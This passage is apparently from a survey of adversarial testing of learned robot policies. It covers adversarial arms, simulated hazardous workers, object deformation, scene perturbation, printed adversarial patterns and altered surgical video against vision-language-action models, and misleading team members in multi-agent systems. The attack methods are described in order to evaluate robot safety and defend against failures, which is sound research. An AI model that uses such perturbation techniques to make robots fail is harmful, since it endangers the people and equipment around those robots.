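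*Dual-Arm Adversarial Robot Learning* (Aljalbout, 2021) proposed a similar arrangement with two real arms but reported no experiments. One arm, the trainer, would reset the scene between attempts, hold objects in different positions and sometimes interfere while the other, the trainee, learned the task. Freezing the trainee's policy would turn this into a test. The proposal includes controllers that track both arms' positions and keep them from colliding. These would protect the equipment but also prevent failures that a safety test looks for, so the tester would have to count how often the controllers intervened.

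### Disturbing a claw's joints

In their other experiment, Jian and colleagues disturbed the joints of a robot claw that has 40 time steps to turn a three-armed object by 180°. As before, α is the largest possible disturbance as a fraction of the largest command. They trained the robust policy, its adversary and an ordinary policy in simulation for 20,000 episodes each. They used α = 0.6 in adversarial training because it produced the strongest policy and the strongest adversary. They then ran the same networks on a real claw without further training.

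The success rates, from 50 trials per setting, were as follows.

| Policy | Disturbance | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random | 100% | 88% | 82% | 38% |
| Ordinary | Learned | 100% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained | Random | 100% | 98% | 94% | 92% |
| Adversarially trained | Learned | 100% | 86% | 4% | 2% |

The whole table probably comes from the real claw, although Jian and colleagues don't label its figures as physical or simulated. They present their simulated results as reward curves, and they quote the 82% and 94% at α = 0.8 when describing the real claw, so only those two entries are clearly physical.

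At α = 0.5, the adversarially trained policy succeeded in 43 of 50 trials under the learned disturbance, so most of the ordinary policy's failures under the same attack were avoidable. At α = 0.8 and above, both policies failed almost every time, so the results don't show whether those failures were avoidable. At α = 1, an adversary that correctly predicts each command can cancel it completely and hold the claw still, whatever the policy does.

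The adversary had never trained against the ordinary policy or on the real claw. If the ordinary policy's 2% success rate was measured on the real claw, the attack worked despite both changes, so it can't depend entirely on quirks of the simulator or of one particular network.

The experiment is less informative about worn motors, which Jian and colleagues give as its motivation, because wear doesn't usually push each joint in the most harmful direction at every moment. The 2% is therefore close to a worst case for errors of a given size, and doesn't predict how a claw with worn motors would perform. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) considers more realistic faults, such as a locked joint, a reduced range of movement or extra friction, which change how the joint carries out a command but not the command itself.

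### A virtual worker in a robot cell

Engineers must look for hazards in an industrial robot cell before it goes into use, and they mostly rely on experience and checklists. In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) automated part of this search by putting a virtual worker into a simulated cell and rewarding it for actions that led to simulated injuries.

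The worker has 36 possible motions, each combining one of six walking movements (such as going forward or turning left by 45°) with one of six upper-body positions (such as upright or bent forward). It walks at 1.6 m/s, the approach speed in an international standard on safeguards. Because adding arm movements would have made the search much larger, the program instead checks at every step whether any arm position would let the worker reach the robot without passing through a fence or other obstacle. This treats reaching as instantaneous, which makes the test stricter than reality.

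Huck and colleagues classified a state as unsafe only if the worker touched the robot and the estimated collision force exceeded the limit for the part of the body touched. They took the limits from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. The estimate uses the robot's speed but not its direction, so the test can also flag contact with a robot that is moving away. A person still has to review each result and decide whether the hazard is realistic.

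This gives a clearer rule for fault than DoubleArmPick has. Safety standards require engineers to consider workers' mistakes as well as normal operation, so a failure counts against the cell even if the worker was clumsy. The equivalent rule for driving would put the following car at fault even when the lead car drives badly.

Each simulation consists of eight 0.2-second motions. There are 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, possible sequences, and Huck and colleagues limited each run to 320 simulations. To choose the sequences, they used the Monte Carlo tree search that Lee and colleagues had developed for testing aircraft software. They compared it with random search in six cells, each with a deliberate flaw, and ran each method ten times per cell. People who hadn't worked on the method designed the cells, which reduced the risk of making the hazards too easy for it to find.

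| Flaw in the cell | Tree search: average simulations needed | Tree search: runs missed | Random search: average simulations needed | Random search: runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening in a barrier is too close to the robot | 16.3 | 0 | 37.4 | 0 |
| Sensor mat doesn't cover the sides of the cell | 131.6 | 1 | 203.4 | 4 |
| Reduced speed is safe for the body but not the head | 83.1 | 0 | 115.8 | 1 |
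| Robot stops too slowly after a worker crosses a light curtain | 14.9 | 0 | 28.5 | 0 |
| Scanner stops one robot but leaves its neighbour running | 69.4 | 0 | 174.3 | 2 |
| Speed limit ignores the weight of the workpiece | 24.6 | 0 | 71.1 | 0 |

Tree search missed the flaw in one of 60 runs, and random search missed it in seven of 60. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Tree search also needed fewer simulations on average in all six cells, which is better evidence that it outperforms random search. Most of these flaws weren't hard to find, since random search found them in 53 of 60 runs.

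Tree search missed the flaw only once, in the cell with the sensor mat. To expose the flaw, the worker has to walk around the mat, reach past the side of the fence and touch the robot while it is moving fast enough to exceed the force limit. In that run, the search found a collision below the limit but not the harmful one. It got stuck at a local optimum, like the search in the earlier two-arm example that stopped 2 cm short of a failure.

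The reward function helps explain why. As in adaptive stress testing, an unsafe state earns a constant, R_E. A run that ends safely earns −1/c, where c is the danger level at the end:

- if the worker is touching the robot, c is the collision force divided by the limit;
- if they are within 1.5 m of each other but not touching, c is the same ratio for the collision that could occur, multiplied by e^(−distance) and capped at 1;
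- if they are further apart or a barrier fully separates them, c is 0.01.

A worker who stays far away therefore earns −100, contact at half the force limit earns −2, and contact at 90% of the limit earns about −1.1. Nearly all the improvement comes from getting close to the robot, and very little comes from turning a mild collision into a harmful one. A large R_E would make a harmful collision much more valuable, but only once the search had found one. Huck and colleagues acknowledge that their search can't yet handle local optima or several hazards in the same cell.

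The robots in these cells followed fixed programs, and the flaws were in the fences, sensors and speed limits, so the results don't show how often an arm with a learned policy would fail. Huck and colleagues also assumed that the same worker movements always produce the same robot reaction. Their method needs only a simulator, and they suggest it could be useful for systems containing neural networks. An arm with a learned policy that changed its path in response to the worker would make the search harder, because each of the worker's movements could change where the danger was.

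### Small mistakes first

Eight motions last only 1.6 seconds, long enough for the worker to walk about 2.6 m, so the test can't find an accident that begins when someone skips a step and ends half a minute later. For longer routines, *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) used whole work steps as the worker's actions.

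In one example, a worker fetches parts for a robot, and an automated vehicle takes the finished parts away. The worker normally walks to the store, picks up a part, waits for the vehicle to pass, walks back, puts the part down and waits. With four kinds of action and six steps, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences. Most are impossible, since the worker can't put down a part without first picking one up, and removing these leaves 266. The worker's walking speed and the position of the part on the table can also vary.

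Huck and colleagues ranked the 266 sequences by how many basic errors separate them from the normal routine. An error is an extra action, a missing action, a substituted action or a swap of two neighbouring actions. The error count is an easily computed but rough substitute for the probabilities that adaptive stress testing needs. It treats all errors as equally likely, although forgetting to wait for the vehicle is probably far more common than some other errors.

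The search first simulates sequences in order of their distance from the routine, using the normal walking speed and part position. It then adjusts the speed and position in the most dangerous sequences to make them worse. A sequence counts as hazardous if it produces a collision force above 70% of the limit.

With 500 simulations, this search found an average of 34 hazardous sequences, compared with 26.7 for random search. With 300 simulations, the averages were 16.9 and 17.2, but the sequences this search found were closer to the routine, with an average of 2.6 errors compared with 3.0 for random search.

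Much of this pattern comes from how the search divided its simulations, since it reserved 60% of them for the first stage. With 500 simulations in total, the first stage had 300, enough to try all 266 sequences, so their order didn't affect which ones it tried. The improvement over random search must have come from concentrating on dangerous sequences in the second stage. When the total was 300, the first stage had only 180, so the search left out the 86 sequences furthest from the routine. This meant missing some unlikely hazards to focus on likelier ones, which is usually worthwhile when time is short.

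A variant that chose sequences at random in the second stage, with higher odds for more dangerous ones, did worse than plain random search in both cases because it ran too many simulations of sequences unlikely to cause harm. It found averages of 23.7 and 11.9.

A later study, *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022), compared tree search with random search in two cells, giving each method 500 simulations. Tree search found more of the dangerous sequences in the cell where they were rare, and random search found more in the cell where they were common. When failures are common, almost any search will find some, and tree search may waste simulations by returning to the same branch.

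A third method found more than either of the other two. It first used a simplified formal model of the cell to list every sequence that might be dangerous, then checked those sequences in the simulator. Because the model left out timing, the list included any order of events that could conceivably put a person and a moving robot in the same place. Producing the list took at most a second, while 500 simulations took about half an hour.

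The formal model's simplifications also caused mistakes. In the more complex cell, the model correctly identified 44 dangerous sequences but raised 39 false alarms and missed 11 sequences that were dangerous in the simulator. In some of the missed cases, the worker was bending over a part and pressed the start button with an elbow, and the robot hit the worker's head. The formal model could not represent an accidental press, so even a complete search of it could not have found these cases.

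### Learned arms and human-like adversaries

In *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, He, Erickson and colleagues (2023) froze a robot arm's learned policy and trained a simulated person to make it fail, a test that resembles the lead-car experiment more closely than Huck's tests do. The robot arm is attached to a seat and has to scratch an itch on the person's arm, but only the person knows where the itch is. Both receive a reward for scratching the right place and a penalty for contact anywhere else. The policy succeeded almost every time with the simulated person it had trained with.

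A person who can move in any way at all will defeat almost any policy, so He and colleagues included human-like movement in the adversary's objective. Let π_R be the arm's policy, π_H the original simulated person and π′ the adversarial person. The adversary solves

maximise over π′: −R(π_R, π′) − λ · D(π′ ‖ π_H),

where R is the reward and D measures how much the new person's movements differ from the original's. A separate neural network estimates D by learning to tell the two apart. When λ is zero, the adversary cares only about making the arm fail. When λ is very large, it moves almost exactly like the original person.

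He and colleagues trained adversaries with many values of λ, rather than with fixed limits like the lead car's, and plotted how badly the arm did at each level of naturalness. The area under the curve is a single score, and a lower score means a more robust policy. This avoids choosing one limit in advance, although somebody still has to decide how unnatural a movement can be before the arm may reasonably fail. The researchers found many failures at intermediate levels of naturalness.

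People in virtual reality then tested two arm policies, trained with the same algorithm but different random seeds. Eight novices used the arm normally, while an expert, one of the researchers, deliberately tried to make it collide. At the same level of naturalness, the trained adversaries did more damage than the novices or the expert. The expert also found the policy with the worse score easier to break, and could make the robot arm rotate out of control simply by reaching out.

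This supports the score, but two policies are too few to show that it predicts real performance. The comparison with the expert also has the same weakness as the 2020 manual tests of the followers, because a training algorithm can try far more movements than a person.

He and colleagues used the discovered failures to train the ordinary policy further. Its score improved from 0.630 to 0.473 (lower is better), and it still succeeded every time with the normal simulated person. One existing method for training robust policies scored 0.584, but its success rate with the normal simulated person fell to 83%. Another, PALM, scored 0.668, slightly worse than the ordinary policy's original score, and succeeded 95% of the time with the normal simulated person.

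In this experiment, movements count as natural if they resemble those of a simulated person rather than a real one. He and colleagues did ask 15 novices to compare the adversary's movements with those of earlier users, and the novices' judgements broadly agreed with the naturalness scores. But the network that produces those scores evaluates each moment separately, so it could give a high score to a series of ordinary postures in an order or at a speed that no person would choose.

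### Finding different kinds of failure

A search that keeps finding the same failure may give an engineer only one thing to fix. Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* with quality diversity, a search method that looks for the worst case of each type. It divides scenarios into a grid by features such as the distance between objects and the robot's confidence in a wrong guess about the person's goal. It keeps only the worst scenario in each grid cell, so finding the same failure again adds nothing. This could help with both the local optimum in Huck's cell and the lead-car adversary that repeated one kind of crash.

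In one task, a person puts labels on three packages while an arm stamps them. The arm's programmed planner predicts which package the person is reaching for and sends the arm to a different one. The search varied the packages' positions to find layouts that made the job take a long time. To reduce the number of simulations, a neural network predicted the outcome of each layout, and the simulator checked the promising ones. After 10,000 simulations, this method had found a better collection of difficult scenarios than random search in all three settings tested.

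In one failure, two packages were behind the arm and one was in front. The planner favoured movements with a low expected cost, so the arm moved towards the front package just as the person reached for it. This looks like a fault in the planner, because the arm could have waited until the person's goal was clearer. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) describes a harder case, in which the simulated person moves too fast for the robot to work out the goal, and both go for the same object. Perhaps no planner could identify the goal in time, but a careful one could still slow the arm down. Whether the robot is at fault depends on whether it must predict the person's goal or only avoid harm when its prediction is wrong.

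### Simulated people who follow a script

Recent benchmarks test more capable learned policies around people, but the people don't adapt to find a policy's weaknesses. *HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fixes each interruption in advance and uses the same ones for every policy. All three learned policies succeeded in only 10% of tasks with an intruding person, while the best reached 53% when the person gave instructions and 50% when the person collaborated. *RePO-VLA* (2026) uses "adversarial" for trials in which a person disturbs a real arm once, at a stage chosen beforehand. Neither test searches for the most damaging interruption, so a policy's worst-case success rate could be lower still.

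In *HARP-Bench*, Zhou, Zong and colleagues (2026) tested four learned policies on 37 tasks with animated people, who might take an object the robot needs, do part of its job or work nearby. The most successful policy was π₀, which turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. It completed 19% of the tasks but touched the person in 20.7% of episodes. A simpler imitation-learning policy called ACT completed 10% and touched the person in 10.2%, so choosing between the two on task success alone would favor the one that touched people about twice as often.

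Zhou and colleagues also ran a programmed controller that knew the objects' positions, the person's position and what the person was doing. It completed 99% of the tasks without any collisions. A controller with that information could therefore have avoided nearly all the learned policies' failures. The learned policies worked from camera images, so this doesn't show that they could have done the same. A fairer standard would be a controller that receives only what the cameras show.

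An adversary would be more useful on tasks that a policy usually completes, because it can add little to a test that the policy already fails most of the time. π₀ stacked three bowls in 93% of episodes with a person working nearby, but in only 32% when a person interrupted the same task. The first setting would be a good place to start an adversarial test, because nearly every new failure would come from something the person did.

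## Tests that alter the objects, scene or images a robot arm works with

A tester can make a robot arm fail without putting another arm or a person next to it, by changing the shape of an object, the lighting, the contents of the table or the camera image. In most of these tests, the adversary makes all its choices before the arm starts to move. If θ stands for those choices (such as the position of each object and the colour of the table), the adversary solves

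minimise over θ: the success rate of the frozen policy in scene θ.

Searching over these alterations is usually easier than controlling a second arm, which needs a new decision at every time step. The failures are also easier to reproduce, since an engineer can print the same plug or lay out the same table again. But nothing in the scene reacts to the arm, so the test can't show what happens when a neighbour responds to the arm's movements.

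### Reshaping the object

Goel and colleagues represented each object as a mesh, a surface made of small triangles, and searched for deformations that would make a policy fail:

1. GPT-4o, a model that works with images and text, receives four views of the object with numbered points on its surface. It suggests which points to move (the handles). Other points, the anchors, stay fixed.
2. The program moves the handles by random amounts, and a mesh-editing method spreads the movement smoothly over the rest of the surface.
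3. A simulator runs the frozen policy on each new shape from many starting positions.
4. The program keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates, copies them, shifts a random subset of their handles and repeats the test.

The search needs only the success rates, so it works on a black-box policy. The tester can also limit the average handle movement to τ:

(1/M) · Σ ‖dᵢ‖ ≤ τ,

where dᵢ is the displacement of handle i and M is the number of handles. If a shape exceeds the limit, the program shrinks all the displacements by the same factor. Because this limits only the average, one handle can still move a long way if the others barely move.

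The table gives each drop in success rate as a percentage of the original rate. For example, a 76.3% drop from a 90% success rate leaves about 21%.

| Task | Handles chosen by GPT-4o | Handles chosen by hand | With limited movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 76.3% | 63.4% | 58.3% |
| Opening a drawer | 61.9% | 98.9% | 44.7% |
| Inserting a plug, policy given positions only | 67.4% | 74.0% | 60.9% |
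| Inserting a plug, policy given a 3D scan | 77.7% | 71.7% | 43.4% |

The limited tests used handles chosen by GPT-4o for grasping and by people for the other tasks. Neither method was consistently better. GPT-4o did poorly with USB connectors, which Goel and colleagues suspect were rare in its training data.

Random search did surprisingly well on the 22 objects in the grasping test. Random deformations of GPT-4o's handles produced a drop of 65.1%, compared with 76.3% for the full method. The gap between random and learned disturbances was far larger in Jian and colleagues' claw experiment. Random search seems to work in the grasping test because many slightly odd shapes defeat the policy.

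Each reported drop comes from the worst shape found, so it partly reflects chance. If a policy succeeded half the time on each of 100 shapes and the tester ran 64 trials per shape, the lowest measured rate would typically be about 34%. Retesting the worst shape with new trials avoids this bias. Goel and colleagues ran 40 real-arm trials per plug. Success rates with two deformed plugs were 22.5% and 55%, close to the 25% and 45% measured in simulation, so chance explains little of the drop for these plugs. In 20 grasping trials per object, success fell from 80% to 30% for a mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% for a screwdriver.

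The plug failures were avoidable, because the retrained policies inserted the same two plugs in at least 82.5% of real trials. There is no comparable evidence that the grasping failures were avoidable. A different grasp might have held the deformed screwdriver, or the new shape might be hard for that gripper to hold.

### Changing the lighting, colours and layout

In *RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024), the adversary is a reinforcement-learning agent that changes the robot arm's surroundings. In the simpler version, the agent applies changes from a fixed list one after another, such as making the table black and then halving the light. It earns a positive reward when the arm fails and a negative one when the arm succeeds. After training, the probability the agent assigns to each change serves as an estimate of how likely that change is to cause a failure.

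A second version makes predictions about changes that aren't on the list. Sagar and colleagues recorded successful and failed runs, then trained a network to turn each run's image and a short description into 512 numbers, which locate the run as a point in a space. Training places runs with the same outcome close together and runs with different outcomes far apart. The agent explores this space without running the robot. For each point it proposes, the program uses the outcome of the nearest recorded run.

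This lets the search use few resources, but the agent never observes a new failure. It can only predict that a new situation will resemble a recorded one, so it could easily miss kinds of failure that aren't in the recordings.

Sagar and colleagues tested the agent on 500 pairs, each with one success and one failure. It ranked the failure as more likely to fail in 76% to 84% of pairs, depending on the task. GPT-4o averaged 54.3% over the same tasks after seeing five examples, little better than guessing.

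The agent's accuracy on 21 unseen changes was between 61% and 80%. The lower figure is weak evidence of skill, since guessing by coin flip would get at least 13 of 21 right about 19% of the time. Accuracy also depends on how many of the changes cause failures. If 80% of them did, a program that always predicted failure would be 80% accurate.

The predictions were still useful for repairing a policy. Further training on the failures the agent ranked highest raised a block-lifting policy's success rate from 67.9% to 92.8%. Training on all the known failures instead used about seven times as much data and raised the rate to only 85.5%.

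*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests policies that turn camera images and written instructions into robot motion. It runs the robot in every new scene instead of relying on recordings. The search adjusts 25 numbers, including object positions, the camera angle, the position of the light and the background colour. If a change contradicts the instruction, for example by moving a bowl away from the plate it should be next to, the program makes the smallest correction that makes the scene match the instruction again. Like the quality-diversity search for human-robot scenarios, this search keeps the worst scene of each type, but it defines the types by the policy's internal response to its first view of the scene.

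The policy attempts each scene four times, and a scene scores zero if every attempt fails. This rule excludes impossible scenes, because any scene that scores well has at least one recorded success. However, a policy with a 20% chance of success on a scene fails all four attempts about 41% of the time, so the rule also discards many hard but possible scenes.

### A dangerous object in the arm's path

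*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts unsafe behaviour, such as picking up a knife or knocking over a cup, whereas the tests so far count failure to complete the task. It adds one object to an ordinary scene and leaves the instruction unchanged. It first records where the gripper travels, closes or moves back and forth in normal runs, then places the object in one of those areas. If the arm behaves safely, *RedVLA* moves the object about a centimetre towards the nearest relevant point on the gripper's path and tries again, up to ten times.

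Zhang and colleagues tested six vision-language-action models. The rate of unsafe behaviour ranged from 64.9% for OpenVLA, the least capable of the six, to 95.5% for π₀.₅, a successor to π₀. In the same scenes, π₀.₅ completed its task 62.1% of the time, so it must have both completed the task and behaved unsafely in at least 57% of runs, all of which a test of task success alone would have counted as successes.

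When the researchers reran the finished scenes on π₀.₅, it behaved unsafely in 59.3% of single runs, and at least one of five runs was unsafe in 87.7% of scenes. The 95.5% probably counts any unsafe run during the rounds of adjustment, and is not the chance that a finished scene causes unsafe behaviour.

Initially placing the object where the arm usually goes produced unsafe behaviour in 57.0% of single runs, and moving it afterwards added only about two percentage points for this model. An engineer could choose that initial placement by hand after watching a few normal runs.

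More capable models were generally less safe in this test. OpenVLA completed 76.5% of ordinary tasks, while an improved version completed 97.1% and was unsafe in 90.5% of the risky scenes. Less capable models may look safer only because the arm often fails to reach the part of the table where the tester placed the hazard.

Zhang and colleagues require that the task remain possible, but they don't require a way to complete it without the unsafe event. Many of the failures still look avoidable, since an arm can usually go around a stationary cup. However, in one of the ten groups of scenes, none of the six models ever completed the task, so those runs don't show that a safe solution existed.

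They also built a guard that monitors the internal signals of π₀ and stops the arm when it predicts danger. The guard cut unsafe behaviour from 90.9% to 31.4% on tasks like those in its training and from 98.3% to 46.7% on two new tasks. It lowered success in ordinary scenes by about 4 and 10 percentage points respectively. Followers in *ARC* did badly against new adversaries, which suggests that the guard needs retesting with the search run against the guarded policy.

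### Printed patterns in the camera's view

A printed pattern doesn't block the arm or change the object, so the task stays just as easy for a policy that ignores the pattern. Liu and colleagues designed a pattern on FastWAM that cut LaWAM's average success rate to about 42%. Their second version, which used a different measure of how much the pattern disturbed FastWAM's internal signals, cut it to about 37%. Each figure comes from 400 simulated runs, so chance can't explain the gap between either version and a random pattern.

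The effect varied widely between groups of tasks. With the stronger version, LaWAM's success fell from 100% to 16% on one group, while on another it fell only to 63%. The pattern also reduced π₀'s average success from 93% to about 25%, although a random pattern alone reduced it to 76%.

The patterns' location also mattered, since LaWAM still succeeded in about 80% to 91% of runs when the same patterns were elsewhere on the table. A poster or label that happened to be in view would therefore probably do much less harm than a deliberately placed pattern. Liu and colleagues also report that printed versions of both patterns disrupted a real robot, but the main paper gives no success rates for those trials.

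Some defences try to hide the pattern from the policy. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks for areas that draw unusual attention from the policy, discounts those where the arm itself accounts for the attention, and tries several ways of covering the rest. Under an earlier pattern attack, OpenVLA's success rate was 0% without a defence, 40.8% with an existing defence and 52.9% with RECLAIM. Across four kinds of attack, the success rate with RECLAIM ranged from 38.3% to 54.6%.

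The defended policy takes an average of 549 milliseconds per control step. A person walking at 1.6 m/s, the speed of Huck and colleagues' virtual worker, covers almost 0.9 m in that time. The defence could therefore make an arm too slow to react to people, even if the delay is acceptable when the arm works alone.

### Altered video in robotic surgery

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, changed the video, much as the drone tests changed a reported position. They used a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot to move pieces of foam and push a needle through artificial tissue. The robot ran three kinds of learned policy, none of which is in clinical use. The attacker knew each policy's weights and could alter the video on its way to the policy, but couldn't send commands to the robot.

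The first of three attacks applied the same faint pattern to every image. The second calculated a new pattern for each image, which took up to five seconds. The third used a trained network that, within about 20 milliseconds, made changes resembling a shift in lighting. The last two attacks adapt to each camera image, unlike a printed pattern or a reshaped plug.

The 620 physical trials include controls without an attack and with random noise, and each condition had only 10 trials. Jin and colleagues report that success fell by an average of 61%, by which they mean percentage points. The published success rates average about 72% without an attack and 11% with one, a relative drop of about 85%. They also report an average drop of 67% for π₀ under attacks meant only to disrupt it. That figure can't be correct in percentage points, because π₀ succeeded in only 60% of trials without an attack.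 The published rates for π₀ give a drop of 57 points.

Random noise lowered average success by only about 5 percentage points, so most of the damage came from the design of the attacks. Average success fell to about 31% under the single fixed pattern and to 2% or less under the two attacks that adapted to each image.

Jin and colleagues also tried to steer the robot in a chosen direction, with much weaker results. The average shift in that direction was at most 4.6% of the normal movement, and sometimes the robot moved slightly the other way. These attacks still made the robot fail, but the attacker had little control over how it failed.

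Human supervision offered limited protection. In an informal test, nine students watched recordings and pressed a key when they noticed something wrong. Average delays ranged from 1.8 to 6.3 seconds, depending on the attack, and the gripper strayed by an average of 12 to 43 mm.

The researchers tested two defences on one policy and the foam task:

| Defence | No attack | Fixed pattern | New pattern for each image | Lighting-like changes |
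|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| JPEG compression | not reported | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 30% | 30% | 20% | 0% |

JPEG compression discards fine detail, so it may remove some of the faint patterns, but it leaves broad changes of brightness. Its apparent improvements could be due to chance, since each condition had 10 trials. Against the fixed pattern, adversarial training was worse than no defence, and it made the policy fail most of the time even without an attack. Neither defence had any effect against the lighting-like changes.

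### What the results mean for a shared workspace

These tests find weaknesses in how policies see and grasp objects. A second arm could trigger some of these weaknesses by accident, for example by casting a shadow, hiding part of an object from the camera or putting a tool where the first arm usually moves. But the tests don't measure whether a policy detects something approaching, predicts where it will go or slows down in time.

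A system can do well around stationary obstacles and badly around moving ones. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, tested π₀.₅ with a safety filter that adjusts the arm's commands to keep the gripper away from obstacles. One version of the filter recorded the obstacle's position only at the start. In one group of tasks, its collision rate was 9% or 36% with a stationary obstacle, depending on where the obstacle stood, and 90.5% with a moving one, about the same as the 90% without any filter. A version that updated the positions at every step reduced the rate with the moving obstacle to 30.5%. The first version had slightly fewer collisions with stationary obstacles, so it would have seemed better in tests that used only those.

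However, movement alone doesn't make a scene harder. Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, tested π₀.₅ near objects that it should leave alone. Across six conditions, including one with a stationary object, it completed 62.9% of its tasks and disturbed the object in 65.6% of runs. It disturbed the object in 79% of runs when the object circled within a small area, but in 46% when the object moved 30 cm and stopped, probably because the object often left the arm's path. An adversary that controlled the movement would have no reason to move the object out of the way.

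Some recent benchmarks treat perception and shared space as separate problems. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) puts lighting, camera angle, hidden objects and adversarial patterns in one family of hazards, and interference with a collaborator in another. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) has separate tests for table clutter and moving stand-ins for people.

In the tests by Park and colleagues and by Agarwal and Raghunathan, obstacles followed paths chosen in advance. Jian and colleagues' second arm could respond to the first, but their results don't show whether the first arm failed because of what it saw or because it reacted badly to the second arm's movement. A tester could investigate this by stopping the second arm at the point where the first usually fails and rerunning the trial. If the first arm still fails with a clear route to the block, the movement can't be the cause, and the scene and image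 tests described here are a good way to look for the fault.

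## Simulated tests of robot teams with a hostile or compromised member

A robot's body can mislead another robot's policy, much as a printed pattern can. In the best-known example, which Gleave and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020, an adversary beat a trained runner by lying on the ground.

### Winning without standing up

The policies under test had practised for at least 680 million time steps against earlier versions of their opponents, while the adversaries trained for 20 million. In a penalty shoot-out, the adversarial goalkeeper never stood up. In sumo wrestling, where a robot that falls over loses, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. In 88% of games against one opponent, that opponent fell while trying to tackle it. Against two others, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less often than an ordinary wrestler did.

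Strange behaviour alone doesn't explain these wins. Gleave and colleagues also tried opponents that moved at random or lay limp. These won 30% to 50% of the penalty shoot-outs but less than 1% of the running and sumo games, even though the random opponent caused internal signals in the other robot's network almost as unusual as those the adversary caused. A tester who tries a few odd movements by hand and sees no failure therefore learns little about what a search would find.

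Retraining the runner to resist the first adversary made it play badly against a normal opponent. Training against a mixture of the adversary and the normal opponent worked better, although the normal opponent still won 57% of games, up from 48% before retraining. New adversaries beat the retrained runners by lying where the runners would trip over them. The first adversary had made the runner fall without touching it, so retraining at least forced the adversary to physically block the runner.

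### What changes in a team

In those games, each robot had practised against an opponent that was trying to win. The members of a cooperative team earn the same reward, so each learns to rely on the others to do their part and to treat their movements as useful information. A bad member can therefore mislead the others as well as neglect its own job. Its teammates can also compensate. If one of four robots carrying a table slows down, the other three can slow down too. The harm depends on how the teammates respond, as it did in the drone swarms with false position data.

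*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) calls a member "Byzantine" if it malfunctions or an intruder controls it, but it keeps acting and appears to work. Such a member is harder to detect than one that stops. *Safety in Embodied AI* lists RoboRebound as one possible defence. RoboRebound extends methods for tolerating Byzantine faults to physical robots that may block paths or cause collisions.

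A team can also fail when every member is working properly. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such failures by comparing the agents' predictions. Agents that share a reward should predict about the same total reward from the same situation. If one predicts 100 and another predicts 20, their predictions of what will happen next are probably incompatible. Their method, DisQ, runs tests only from starting positions where the predicted rewards differ by more than a threshold. In most configurations across four simulated environments, it found more failures than random or genetic search.

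DisQ works only for agents that calculate such predictions, and it misses disagreements that arise later in a run. But a tester needs some measure of how often the team fails without a hostile member before blaming failures on one.

### Adversarial Minority Influence

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, trained one member of a team to mislead the others. The adversary replaces the first member, and the rest keep their frozen policies. The method, AMI, has three parts:

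1. A network learns to predict each teammate's next action from the current state and everybody's current actions. It learns from observed behaviour, so it doesn't need the teammates' weights.
2. A second reinforcement-learning agent picks a target action for each teammate at every step. It learns by maximising the adversary's reward, so it looks for combinations of actions that make the whole team fail in the long run.
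3. The adversary earns its ordinary reward plus a bonus when its teammates' predicted actions are close to the targets.

The adversary's total reward at each step is

r = r_adv + λ · Σ closeness(predicted action of teammate i, target action for teammate i),

summed over the teammates. The weight λ balances causing failure directly against influencing the others. With λ = 0, the method is the same as the one Gleave and colleagues used. Very large values made the attack worse, partly because errors in the predictions then had too much effect.

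A common measure of an adversary's influence on a teammate is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the adversary's action reduces uncertainty about the teammate's next action. An adversary can raise this number without influencing anyone. For example, a robot that turns left whenever its teammate is about to turn left makes the teammate's next move easier to predict but does not change it. Li and colleagues therefore removed the part of the formula that rewards such copying. When they put it back, the attack on a simulated running robot did worse than Gleave and colleagues' simpler method.

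AMI outperformed four other attacks in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. Six tasks were battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, and the other six used robot bodies whose joints were controlled by different agents. In a battle of ten units against eleven, the attacker's teammates arrived in two groups at different times and spread their fire across several enemies, whereas a normal team would destroy the enemies one by one.

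A team can lose a battle because it has one fewer useful fighter, even if the adversary misled no one. Repeating the test with a member that stands still throughout would show how much of the loss comes from lacking that fighter's help. The attack's lead over Gleave and colleagues' method is better evidence that the adversary influenced its teammates, since the adversary in that method could also withhold its help. In the tasks with a single body, an adversarial joint can drag against the others, so a slower robot doesn't show that the other joints' policies responded badly.

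### A trial with ten small robots

Li and colleagues also tested AMI on ten small, wheeled e-puck2 robots in an indoor arena. The robots started scattered and had to gather in one place. The researchers trained all the policies, including the adversary's, in simulation and did not update them in the arena. They ran each attack 10 times.

Under the other attacks, the adversary drove away and its nine teammates gathered as usual, but under AMI, one teammate joined the adversary instead of the main group. AMI's average score was 5.43 points higher than the next best attack's, and its lead over every other attack was statistically significant.

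The score is a weak measure of influence because it increases with the distances between all ten robots, so an adversary can raise it by driving off alone without misleading any other robot. The teammate's final position is better evidence, but Li and colleagues show it in a photograph and don't report how many of the ten runs ended that way. The failure was also mild, since eight robots still gathered and nothing in the task made the separation dangerous.

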